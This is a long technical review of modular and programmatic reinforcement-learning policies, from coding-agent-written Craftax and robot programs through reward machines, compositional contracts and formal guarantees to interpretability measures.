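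The number of skills in PSN's library levelled off during training and fell towards the end, while Voyager's kept growing. A few skills, such as those for setting up a crafting table and getting a resource, ended up with many callers. A person would want to read these first, since understanding them helps with many others.

Shi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to refactor Voyager's library after training. It turned 58 skills into 65, of which 20 were short wrappers around seven new general skills. The refactored library succeeded on 69% of a set of combined tasks, compared with 85% for PSN's. Shi and colleagues conclude that refactoring works best during learning, when the system can test each change. But the two libraries came from different systems, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

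### From whole episodes to saved games

PSN tests a skill by whether the current task succeeds. In a much longer task, a component may do its own job well and still leave the agent in a bad position thousands of steps later. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) studies how to judge changes to components in such tasks.

Craftax is a survival game with nine floors, numbered 0 to 8. The player has 100,000 actions to gather resources, make equipment, stay fed, fight monsters and descend to the final boss on the last floor. Every world is different. The policy receives a symbolic map of the 9 × 11 squares around the player, so it does not need a vision system. It is a C program that keeps its own maps and notes. It contains no neural network, and no language model runs during play.

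Coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and revised this program. They could read the game's source code and restore saved games during development, but the program itself could use only what the player sees. Gallego changed the feedback they received in stages. Afterwards, he ran the versions from every stage on the same 2,048 new worlds:

| Feedback | How the agents judged a change | Reached the last floor |
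|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | Total reward, then how often the player reached the deepest floors | 0.29% |
| Floor by floor | How often the player got from one floor to the next | 10.45% |
| Saved games | How often the player reached the last floor from a saved game | 15.09% |
| Persistent goals | The same, from the start of a goal that may span several floors | 30.18% |
| Further work on goals, beliefs and shared modules | Accuracy of the program's beliefs, and reaching the last floor | 50.49% |

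When scored on whole episodes, the agents stopped making progress. The program reached the last floor in only six of the 2,048 worlds, so changing the code for later floors almost never affected the score. Scoring each floor separately helps because the chance of reaching the last floor is the product of the chances of passing each of the eight before it. A player that passed each floor 48% of the time would reach the last one about 0.3% of the time, while one that passed each floor 92% of the time would reach it about half the time. The separate pass rates show which floor causes the most failures.

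A change can help the player reach the next floor sooner but leave it hungry and badly equipped. To detect this, the agents measured continuation value directly. They restored games saved when the player entered a floor, ran the old and new programs from the same save with the same random seed, and compared how often each program reached the last floor.

Some behaviour spans more than one floor. For example, a player on floor 7 may need to go back to floor 6 for food. In about a third of the episodes that reached floor 7, the player died on a trip to an earlier floor. Gallego had the agents reorganise the program into goals with rules for when to start, finish or give up, much like options. A trip for food is a goal that temporarily interrupts the goal of exploring floor 7. Once a coding agent was responsible for the trips as a separate goal, the share of players who passed floor 7 rose from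 41% to 64%.

### When a local gain is a loss

In the appendix of the Craftax study, Gallego measured how each of 15 modules written in the first round of work on goals affected the chance of reaching the next floor and the chance of reaching the last one. The rank correlation between the two effects was −0.71, so modules that helped more with reaching the next floor tended to help less with reaching the last. Only one module clearly improved both.

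Three versions of the code for floors 3 and 4 raised arrivals at floor 5 by about eight percentage points without any clear gain at floor 8. A different change lowered arrivals at floor 3 by 1.85 points but raised arrivals at floor 8 by 4.33 points. A developer who tested each part separately would have kept the three versions and discarded the other change.

Other local measures were just as unreliable. One planner halved the time the player spent without water, but it led the player past guarded water and lowered arrivals at the last floor by 2.34 points. Another change raised the player's average armour on entering floor 5 from 4.30 to 4.54 but had no measurable effect on arrivals at the last floor. In the next round, 19 changes looked good on a local measure, but none clearly helped the player reach the last floor.

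Testing a single use of a change was also misleading. Of 15 changes that seemed to help when the program used them once, nine lost some or all of their benefit when the program used them every time they applied. Gallego kept nine of the 152 changes proposed over these two rounds.

Local feedback is still useful. Floor-by-floor feedback had earlier raised arrivals from 0.29% to 10.45%, by far the largest relative improvement. The negative correlation comes from a later round, when the agents had perhaps already found most of the changes that helped both locally and overall. Local feedback was also necessary at the start. When Gallego gave agents the saved-game method but no existing program, they proposed 31 changes and could not accept any, because the player never reached the last floor, which left nothing to compare.

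The agents also did more work at each stage, which could explain some of the progress. Gallego checked this with two runs that had the same budget but less guidance. In the first, the agent had only the final objective and had to choose how to measure progress. It devised its own floor-by-floor feedback but reached only 1.46%, compared with 4.74% in the corresponding round of the main run. In the second, agents continued from the 15.09% version without the instructions about goals and reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08% in the main run. So about half of that round's improvement might have happened without those instructions. Each comparison rests on one run.

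### A fixed machine and a rule program

The finished program was one large piece of code that mixed general knowledge of Craftax with a strategy for reaching the last floor. Gallego had coding agents separate the two. The "machine" contains what any objective would need, including maps, resource estimates, navigation and crafting. The "rule program" contains the strategy, written as 149 rules in order of priority, along with 152 helper definitions. At each step, the policy takes its action from the first rule that applies. Rules for survival and combat come before those for making progress through the floors.

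This is close to what Parnas recommended, because the machine hides details that a change of strategy should not affect. To see how complete the separation was, Gallego counted the places where the code named a particular floor, and about 95% of them ended up in the rule program.

Reorganising so much code could easily have introduced mistakes. The agents therefore recorded every action the pre-split program took and the skill that chose it, and ran the new version in the same worlds. Any difference counted as a failure, and there were no differences across 320 worlds and 15.6 million decisions. This test is much stricter than comparing scores, since two programs can reach the last floor equally often while behaving differently. But it does not prove that the two versions always match. The agents never had access to 256 of the worlds, and finding no mismatch in those is compatible with a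 mismatch in about 1% of all worlds.

With the machine fixed, a new objective needs only a new rule program. Gallego had agents write a "goal compiler", a Python function that turns a task description into rules. A task is a sequence of up to eight stages, such as this one:

```
reach floor 1
return to floor 0
collect 6 coal, and keep at least 2 from then on
reach floor 2
```

Five coding agents each wrote a compiler independently, using 16 training tasks of two to four stages. Gallego tested all five compilers on 48 new tasks, many of them longer than any in training. No language model was involved at this point, and nobody adjusted the rules for the new tasks. The compiled programs completed 71.30% of the attempts, compared with 36.20% for a baseline:

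| Number of stages | Compiled rules | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 74.88% | 57.03% |
| 5–6 | 71.80% | 34.18% |
| 7–8 | 67.23% | 17.38% |

The baseline is weak. It is the original rule program with a filter that stops it from spending materials it has to keep, and it has no rules for pursuing the requested stages. It probably completed a third of the attempts only because the original strategy gathers materials and visits floors anyway. A simple fixed controller that travels to each requested floor and gathers each requested material is a fairer comparison, but it scored only 36.91%. Having to keep materials often prevented the player from making tools, and the compiled rules accounted for this. On a subset of 12 tasks, the compilers scored 69.48%, about the same as a separate search for each task, which scored 65.62%.

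These numbers cover only a narrow kind of transfer. All the tests used floors 0 to 3 and four common materials, which the machine could already handle, so the compilers recombined existing skills without having to learn new ones. People supplied the task language and the meaning of each stage. The main program was developed only once, in one game, and Gallego decided when to change the feedback after seeing where progress had stalled. Another attempt with the same sequence might turn out differently.

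### What still runs on the robot

On a real robot, a program also has to find objects in camera images and move them. Several 2026 systems have coding agents write the program, but differ in how much they leave to neural networks while the robot is working.

*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only one neural network while a task is running: SAM 3, which outlines objects in images. Geometry and rules that people can check by hand determine everything else. Claude Opus 5.5 develops the program in simulation as a graph of steps, each with conditions for starting and finishing and a route to follow if it fails, and the researchers then freeze the program. Across ten simulated tasks, success on the development layouts rose from 30.0% for the first versions to 86.2% for the final ones. Success was 83.6% in a wider set of trials, but some of those trials had helped to select the programs.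 The clearest evidence comes from eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, where frozen programs succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, compared with 72 of 80 in simulation.

Of the 18 failures on the real robot, six began with vision, for example when a reflection hid an object. Eight happened during physical contact, such as when a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. The other four were handoff errors between steps, in which a step ended too early or too late. The program's checks on individual steps also missed many errors in simulation. Late in development of a tool-storage task, 24 of 26 failed episodes had passed every check. Some tools were in their slots but tilted, and the agent eventually added a skill that measures the tilt and presses the raised side down.

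*HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) relies more on neural networks. A fixed program finds objects, plans movements and checks results, but a neural action model carries out delicate steps such as grasping and placing, turning camera images and an instruction into robot movements. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of tabletop tasks with rearranged objects or altered instructions, the action model succeeded 34.9% of the time alone and 96.5% with the program. The test included the layouts used in development. A person can read in the program when it calls for a grasp and what it checks afterwards, but not how the network performs the grasp.

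The program also worked with a different action model. When the team replaced the original model with DreamZero and left the program unchanged, the success rate on one group of tasks was 73.4% with rearranged objects and 84.4% with altered instructions. DreamZero alone had scored 0.6% and 9.6%. Most of the ability to handle these changes therefore came from the program, although the results still depended on which action model did the grasping.

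The Darwin Agent Team argues that code alone cannot provide the dexterity of a trained action model, and cites a code-only system that scored 18.3% on an easier version of these tasks. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, reached 99% across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks with programs that call vision, planning and control functions but no neural action model. Their coding agent used Claude Opus 5.5. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same system scored 72% on 60 of the tasks, so much of the apparent limit on code came from the model writing it. Code itself may still be the limit on tasks that need more precise contact. Sun and colleagues struggled for a long time to get a program to slide a laptop into a slot only about 3 mm wider than it.

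In other systems, a language model keeps running while the robot acts. For two long household tasks, Lu and colleagues' agent writes each block of code after seeing the result of the last one. When their system solved a Rubik's Cube on a real robot, GPT-6 Astra ran throughout and called vision and movement tools as needed. Fu and colleagues' CaP-Agent0 writes new code during every task, so a reader cannot inspect the whole policy in advance. It matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks. A general model can even choose the movements itself. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, used in this way, averaged 22.48% on 42 simulated tasks, slightly better than the best specially trained robot policy in its comparison.

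| System | Does a language model run during the task? | Other neural networks in use |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax program | No | None |
| ReSkill | No | Vision |
| HarnessPAI | No | Vision and, in most settings, an action model |
| ASPIRE | On the household tasks and the Rubik's Cube | Vision |
| CaP-Agent0 | Yes | Vision |

### Shared code, copied code and notes

These robot systems all reportedly reuse skills, but they store different things as skills. Fu and colleagues collected functions from successful programs written by 12 models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the ones that kept recurring. This produced a library of nine functions that new programs can call.

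Sun and colleagues' agent also has a shared library, but it often copies code from one task's program into another's. In four tasks added later, 39% of the 345 task-specific functions were identical to functions in other tasks. A person who has read one copy will recognise the rest, but if the agent fixes a fault in one copy, it has to fix the others separately. The programs are also long, with a median of 578 functions and about 11,700 lines. A typical revision changed only three functions, so a person could follow the changes much more easily than the whole program.

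In ASPIRE, a skill is a note to the coding agent that describes a type of failure, when to expect it and how to fix it, sometimes with a sketch of the code. In one case, a robot could not reach a radio because the program kept sending it to a point too close to a table. The agent fixed this by trying several directions of approach, then saved the idea for other objects near obstacles. *HarnessPAI* keeps similar notes, sorted by the stage of the task where the failure occurred, such as grasping or transport. These notes help an agent write the next program, but they don't appear in it as named components.

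The notes seem to save work. Lu and colleagues gave an agent notes from simulation while it programmed a different, real robot. The agent used 6.6 million tokens to get a working program for lifting a soda can, compared with 61.9 million without the notes, and the program succeeded in 19 of 20 trials instead of 13. For opening and closing a drawer, the agent succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with notes and found no working program without them. In three example tasks from *HarnessPAI*, programs reached full success on the development layouts within two rounds when the agent had notes, and took longer without them.

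A library matters most when the agent cannot practise. After collecting notes from 90 shorter tasks, Lu and colleagues' agent wrote programs for longer tasks without debugging and succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0. Success also rose as the library grew. But when it could debug its programs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% on one set of ten tasks, starting with an empty library. As coding agents improve, stored skills may do less to raise the final success rate and more to reduce the work needed to reach it.

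Lu and colleagues report that outdated or misleading notes can make ASPIRE's agent do worse on some new tasks. A second agent has to reproduce a note's success on the original task before ASPIRE accepts it, but nothing checks the note again as the library grows.

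## Task specifications and guarantees for the assembled system

The preconditions and postconditions in PSN were a language model's guesses, adjusted to fit each new success or failure. Other researchers have a person specify the task's structure and use learning only for the parts. That structure can be a bare list of names or a logical formula with a required probability of success. A more precise structure lets us prove more about the assembled system, even if every part is a neural network.

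### Naming the steps

The lightest kind of structure is a policy sketch, which lists the names of the subtasks in order. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) tested sketches in a crafting game, among other environments. The sketch for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed", and the one for making sticks is "get wood, use workbench". Nobody tells the agent what these names mean, and it earns a reward only for finishing the whole task.

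Each name has its own small neural network, which is shared by every sketch containing that name. At each step, the network chooses either an ordinary action or STOP, which passes control to the next name's network. Because "get wood" comes before the toolshed in one task and before the workbench in another, its network earns the most reward by collecting wood, which both tasks need. Training starts with short sketches and adds longer ones once the agent does well on all the short ones.

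After training, the agent completed 89% of its tasks. A single network that received the whole sketch as an input completed 49%, so most of the benefit came from giving each name its own network. On two new tasks with four steps each, the separate networks succeeded 77% of the time without further training, compared with 1% for the single network. When the new tasks came without sketches, the agent learned which networks to call and succeeded 76% of the time.

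Andreas and colleagues call the resulting components interpretable, and the components' success in new combinations suggests that their behavior roughly matches their names. But sharing a component across tasks ties its behavior to its name only to the extent that the tasks differ. If "get wood" always came just before "use toolshed", the first network could walk to the toolshed before stopping, or leave some of the wood for the second to collect, and the agent would earn the same reward.

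A sketch also fixes the order of the steps, even when the task doesn't require one. Building a bridge in this game, for example, takes iron and wood, and either can come first.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe tasks with a more flexible structure. A reward machine is a state machine that reads events, such as "picked up the key", and gives out rewards. Here is one for the key-and-door task:

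```
state 0:
    if picked_up_key:   reward 0.5, go to state 1
state 1:
    if key_on_target:   reward 0.5, finish
```

This looks like the state machine for parking, but it contains no actions. It defines what counts as progress, and the agent has to learn how to make it. After every step, the machine updates its state:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta\big(u_t,\; L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

The labelling function $L$ lists the events that have just happened, and $\delta$ gives the machine's next state. The agent's policy takes the environment state $s$ and the machine state $u$ as inputs. For the bridge, the machine would have one path that starts with iron and another that starts with wood.

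State 1 means "has picked up the key at some point", because the machine stays there if the agent drops the key. Even in a machine this small, it is easy to misread the state as "has the key". Adding a rule that returns the machine to state 0 when the agent drops the key would make that reading correct, but the agent could then earn 0.5 every two steps by dropping the key and picking it up again. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, that would be worth about 25, compared with at most 1 for finishing the task. A third state that gives no reward for picking up the key again would solve the problem.

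Toro Icarte and colleagues use the machine to speed up learning in two ways. The first, CRM, reuses each experience for every state of the machine. If the agent walks across the target before it has the key, it gets no reward, but CRM can compute the reward for the same step in state 1, so the agent learns about delivering the key while still looking for it. The second, HRM, trains a separate option for each transition in the machine, along with a high-level policy that chooses among the options.

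HRM's options are easier to describe because each has a single purpose, such as "get the coffee", but they are recursively optimal at best. In an office grid world where the agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it, the option for getting coffee goes to the nearest machine, even if another is on a better route to the office. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on a worse policy.

The same thing happened with a simulated cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, it learned to slow down before each point so it could turn quickly, and completed about nine laps per episode. With HRM, it ran at full speed until it reached the point, overshot, and completed about six. When the task was to run through a series of checkpoints in one direction, full speed was the right choice throughout, and HRM did best.

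### From a specification to a route

A reward machine leaves the agent to learn which path through the machine is best. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, plan that path explicitly with a method called DiRL. The user writes a specification in a small language with four constructions: achieve a condition, do one thing and then another, do one thing or another, and keep a condition true throughout. Their example is an agent that starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms:

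```
(achieve top_left or achieve bottom_right); achieve top_right
ensuring avoid_obstacle
```

DiRL turns this into a graph. The nodes are regions of the building and the edges are subtasks, such as getting from the top-left room to the top-right one without touching the obstacle. Each edge gets its own neural policy, and its cost is

$$c = -\log P$$

where $P$ is the policy's success rate. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the success rates, so the route with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. For example, edges that succeed 90% and 80% of the time cost 0.105 and 0.223. The total is 0.328, and $e^{-0.328}$ is 0.72, the same as $0.9 \times 0.8$.

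In this building, no direct path leads from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. The specification does not include this fact, so DiRL has to learn it through training. It trains policies for the edges that leave the start, picks the region that the agent can reach most reliably, and records the states in which the agent arrives there. It then trains policies for the next edges from those states, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. DiRL therefore trains each policy from the states where that policy will start, which avoids the start-state mismatch that makes many chains of policies fail. It also never trains policies for edges that the search does not reach.

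Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on five specifications of increasing length, set in a building with 16 rooms. DiRL learned good policies for all five, while none of the methods they compared it with, including two based on reward machines, succeeded on any beyond the second. The training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. DiRL also learned three tasks in which a robot arm picks up a block and moves it, where the other methods made little progress.

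The finished high-level policy is a list of edges, so a person can read all of it, unlike the neural high-level policies in HPRL and HIPO. However, the agent follows the same list from every state in a region, even if a different route would be better from some of those states.

The search can also choose the wrong list, because it keeps only the most reliable way of reaching each region. If a specification allowed either the fast or the careful way of fetching the key, DiRL would keep the fast one because it gets the key more often. But the fast way finishes in awkward positions, so the whole task would succeed less often unless further training enabled the next policy to work from them.

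DiRL must be able to restart the simulator from any state it has already visited. It must also check every condition in the specification exactly, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a camera.

### A contract for each component

DiRL's success rates describe one particular route. Someone who wants to reuse a component elsewhere needs a promise that holds wherever it starts. In Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, each component has a set of entry states $I$, a set of exit states $F$, a time limit $T$ and a minimum probability $p$. Its contract is

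$$\Pr(\text{reach } F \text{ within } T \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s) \ge p \quad \text{for every } s \in I$$

Two components can be chained only if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. If the states only partly overlap, the first component might finish in a state where the second cannot start.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component guarantees a result on the assumption that it starts in an entry state, and the component before it guarantees that the assumption holds. Suppose the three parts of the key-and-door program have these contracts:

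- `fetch_key` succeeds at least 95% of the time from any starting position.
- `open_door` succeeds at least 98% of the time from any state in which `fetch_key` can succeed.
- `put_key_down_in_next_room` succeeds at least 96% of the time from any state in which `open_door` can succeed.

The agent gets the key at least 95% of the time. The next part's 98% guarantee holds from every permitted state the agent might end in, and therefore for any probability distribution over those states. The same argument applies to the last part, so the whole program succeeds with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.96 \approx 0.894$. Neary and colleagues prove the general version, in which a high-level policy may choose among several routes, by adding up the probabilities of all the routes that reach the goal.

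This avoids multiplying success rates measured from the wrong starting positions. The rest of the program succeeded only 40% of the time after the fast fetch, so its contract could not guarantee a higher rate. To raise that guarantee, a developer would have to improve the rest of the program or narrow the exit states of `fetch_key`, for example to "has the key and is facing the door with a clear path".

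As a chain gets longer, the bound falls even faster than the true success rate, because the contract assumes the worst entry state every time. Suppose each component succeeds 95% of the time from its worst entry state but 99% of the time from the states in which it usually starts:

| Components in the chain | Guaranteed success | Usual success | Contract each needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
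| 3 | 86% | 97% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 99.8% |

With 30 components, the guarantee is still true but says little about how the system normally performs.

### Deciding what to train

Neary and colleagues' method runs the same calculation backwards. Given a required success rate for the whole task, it finds a route and the lowest contracts that would meet the requirement. It then trains the component furthest below its contract, measures it again and recalculates.

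In one test, the agent had to reach the goal of a labyrinth at least 95% of the time without touching lava. Each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. The method first planned the shortest route, through the lava rooms, and trained only the four components on that route. One needed a 97% success rate but had reached only 88% when its training budget ran out. The method then changed the contracts, trained five other components and routed the agent around the lava.

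This took less than two million training steps, compared with about 30 million for a single network. Neary and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because the single network was not given the entry and exit conditions. In a version where the agent rolled a ball with realistic physics, the method needed 450,000 steps, and a single network had not learned the task after 13 million.

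The experiments also included four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. For the first, the method trained three components. For the second, it reused two of those and trained one more. By the fourth, it already had every component it needed, and it calculated that the system would meet the 95% requirement before the agent had taken any steps there. The components could be reused much like subroutines, because the numbers that came with them still applied in a new arrangement.

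However, the theorem's guarantee is only as accurate as those numbers, which Neary and colleagues estimated by experiment. In the grid version, they ran each component 300 times from randomly chosen entry states. Even 300 successes in 300 runs would only rule out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten such components, the guaranteed probability of success would be about 90%.

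Averaging over random starts also hides bad ones. A component that always failed from one of its 50 entry states and always succeeded from the others would score about 98% in tests, but its minimum success rate, which the contract requires, would be zero. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states. In the grid labyrinth, the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones, but this is evidence about typical runs and does not establish the worst case.

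### Proofs instead of measurements

A mathematical model of the environment makes it possible to prove a contract for every entry state. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did this for a simulated racing car in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They trained a separate neural controller for each of five kinds of track segment, then proved that each controller gets the car safely through its segment and leaves it in a state from which the next controller can safely start. The car can therefore complete any track made of these segments. The guarantee does not weaken as the track gets longer, because the guarantee for each segment is certain rather than probabilistic.

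Random disturbances usually rule out such certainty. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of specification graph as DiRL but proves a minimum probability of success for each edge. Along with each policy, the method trains a network that gives every state a number that works like a danger level. To prove a 95% success rate, the level must be at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in every unsafe state, and it must fall on average at each step until the agent reaches its target. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and falls on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. A separate procedure confirms that these conditions hold everywhere.

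Proofs like these remove the uncertainty of sampling, but they apply only to the model. If a real car has less grip than the simulated one, the proof may not cover it. As with Bastani and colleagues' proof for a single tree that balances a pole, the strength of the guarantee depends on the range of starting states and the accuracy of the model.

### Combining goals with AND, OR and NOT

All these methods put components in sequence. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) combines goals instead. An agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares should be able, without more training, to collect blue squares or blue objects that are not squares.

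Ordinary value functions do not contain enough information for this because they record only the value of the best goal. Suppose an agent can finish in any of four rooms. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its return, finishing in a room that satisfies the task adds 2, and finishing in any other room subtracts another 0.1. The agent has learned two tasks, "finish in a top room" and "finish in a left room", and is 10 steps from the top-left room, 3 from the top-right, 4 from the bottom-left and 8 from the bottom-right. The best value for the first task is 1.7, from the top-right room, and for the second it is 1.6, from the bottom-left. Neither value includes any information about the top-left room, the only one that satisfies both tasks.

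Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn an extended value function, which keeps a separate value for each goal. They then combine tasks goal by goal:

$$\text{OR} = \max(Q_1, Q_2) \qquad \text{AND} = \min(Q_1, Q_2) \qquad \text{NOT} = (Q_{\text{all}} + Q_{\text{none}}) - Q$$

Here $Q_{\text{all}}$ is for the task in which every goal is desirable and $Q_{\text{none}}$ for the task in which none is. For the agent in the example:

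| Finishing room | Top | Left | Top AND Left | NOT Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Top-right | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Bottom-left | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Bottom-right | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 |

The agent goes to the room with the highest value in the column for its task. For "Top AND Left", it goes to the top-left room even though it is the farthest away. Two base tasks are enough for all 16 combinations of the four rooms. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also combined "blue" and "square" in a video game, where neural networks estimated the values from the screen.

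The algebra requires strong assumptions. All tasks must take place in the same deterministic environment. Reaching any goal ends the task, and tasks may differ only in their goal rewards, which can take only two values. The algebra cannot express "get the key, then put it on the target" because it cannot represent order. Skill Machines, a later method, adds order by using a reward machine to move from one Boolean combination to the next.

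Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that each entry in the table above can take only one of two values, depending on whether the task asks for that room. The agent therefore needs only $Q_{\text{all}}$ and $Q_{\text{none}}$, however many goals there are. To combine tasks, it can apply AND, OR and NOT to the lists of desirable goals and look up the matching values. In their experiments, learning extra base tasks did not improve final performance. The composition is easy to read because each task is a list of goals, but the list doesn't describe how the agent reaches any of them.

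This separation fails when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the shortest way to room A passes the entrance to room B, and the agent sometimes slips. If the task accepts either room, slipping into B does no harm, so the short way is best. If the task accepts only A, a longer and safer way may be better. The best way to reach A therefore depends on whether B is also acceptable. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every possible set of desirable goals can require a different action. With 16 goals, that is 65,535 sets. In their tests with 16 rooms, combined policies stayed close to the best possible score when the agent rarely slipped and fell further below it as slips became common.

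### An opaque component with a checked contract

A component's contract can be readable even if its contents are not. In Neary and colleagues' labyrinth, a contract requires a component to get from one doorway to another within the time limit at least 95% of the time. The component is a neural network, which in one version works directly from images. Someone who knows the contracts can predict which rooms the agent will go through and calculate a minimum for how often it will reach the goal. They can't predict its path across a room or explain why it sometimes fails.

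By contrast, a person could read every line of the five-line `fetch_key` that circled the walls, but the code could not do everything its name implied. Klissarov and colleagues define modularity as being able to reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for how it was solved. By that definition, the opaque component with a reliable contract is more modular than `fetch_key`.

When the system fails, a developer can use the broken contract to find the component at fault, which is a big improvement over working with a single large network. But the developer can look for a faulty line only if that component is a short program, because a network usually has to be retrained and measured again.

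### What a contract leaves out

A contract covers only the requirements written into it. In the office environment used by Toro Icarte and colleagues, some squares contain decorations that break if the agent steps on them. Their reward machine for delivering coffee ends the episode without a reward if the agent breaks one. Without that rule, an agent that walked through a decoration on the shortest route would still satisfy the specification.

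Neary and colleagues' rolling-ball task provides a less obvious example. Its exit conditions require the ball to be near a certain point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. If they specified only the position, a ball going through the doorway at full speed would satisfy them, and the next component would have to handle a fast-moving ball.

A contract has to hold from every entry state, including unusual ones, but people test only the states they think of. For example, if `fetch_key` sometimes pushes a box in front of the door, "has the key" is still true afterwards. A tester who never puts a box there will measure a high success rate for `open_door`, and multiplying it by the success rate of `fetch_key` will overestimate how often the two succeed in sequence.

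Programming languages such as Dafny partly solve the problem of specifying what must stay unchanged. In Dafny, a procedure must declare which existing objects it may modify, and the verifier rejects any other change. This works because a program's memory contains a known set of objects. A robot moving through a kitchen also drains its battery and moves the air, so the designer has to decide which changes matter, because a rule that nothing else may change would forbid almost everything.

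A success rate also doesn't describe how a component fails. Two components that succeed 95% of the time have the same contract in Neary and colleagues' framework, even if one fails by running out of time and the other by rolling into lava. Someone who cares about the difference needs a separate limit on dangerous failures.

Every condition in a task specification depends on a detector. A reward machine changes state when its labelling function outputs an event, whether or not the event happened. If a vision model misclassifies a coin as the key, the machine will give the reward and move to its next state. A proof about the sequence of events will still hold, but only for the events as the model labelled them.

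## Whether the assembled policy can be understood

A contract lets a person use a component without understanding how it works, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands the assembled policy. The simplest measure of that understanding is the length of the policy's program. Other measures are how long a person takes to run the program by hand, how often a person correctly predicts the next action, and how well a language model can rebuild the program from a plain-English explanation.

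These measures can rank policies differently. The tree with 1,024 leaves is long but quick to run. A loop that moves the agent until it reaches a wall is only two lines long, but someone following it by hand may have to work through a hundred steps.

### Length and running time

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues compared policies on a large scale without human subjects. They used a policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it, and the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of running it once. These measures correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability.

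They started with trained neural networks for 16 tasks, including classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games in which the input was a list of objects instead of pixels. They distilled these networks into linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests use weighted sums instead of single inputs) and small neural networks. Repeating this with different imitation methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 of them for classic control.

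Software libraries can run a large model almost as fast as a small one. When Kohler and colleagues timed the policies in their original form, policies of the same kind scored nearly the same regardless of size. They therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, with every operation written out in order. Here is the core of a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley:

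```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

The car takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.05, the scores are −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so it pushes right. A reader can work out each action with a calculator, but the strategy is hard to see from the numbers.

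Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. So no kind of policy was the most readable when measured by both speed and size.

More readable policies did not always perform worse. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best balance between readability and reward. On Pong, a tree gave the best balance, and the least readable policies failed to solve the game. On Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no distilled policy reached the target score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a task's good policies were.

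These measures reflect a computer's work, which is only a rough guide to a person's. A person takes longer to multiply 30.830 by 0.05 than to compare two numbers, whereas a computer does both about as quickly. Kohler and colleagues point out that their timings agree with earlier user studies of classifiers, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations.

They expect their method to work on combinations of trees, linear policies and networks, but did not test any. Unfolding would also hide the main benefit of subroutines, because it replaces each call with the full text of the procedure. The earlier example of 13 shared procedures would become as long as the version with 121 separate ones, although the shared version gives a reader far less to learn. A fair comparison of composed policies would need to report their length before and after unfolding.

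### Rebuilding a program from an explanation

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 as the reader. Their measure, LINT, works as follows:

1. One copy of the model reads the program and a description of its language. It explains the program in plain English, without going line by line or using programming jargon.
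2. A second copy checks the explanation for jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third copy reads only the explanation and the description of the language, and writes five programs.
4. The score is the similarity between the original program's behaviour and that of the closest of the five.

Bashir and colleagues first tried this on programs for ten standard problems, such as sorting and computing factorials. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten when given ordinary versions of the code, but none when given versions from a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs.

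They then tested policies for the strategy game MicroRTS and made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original and how often it got the same result against ten opponents.

| Policies | Measure | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search | Same action | 95% | 87% | 73% |
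| 20 found by search | Same result | 84% | 71% | 49% |
| 10 written by people | Same action | 98% | 92% | 85% |
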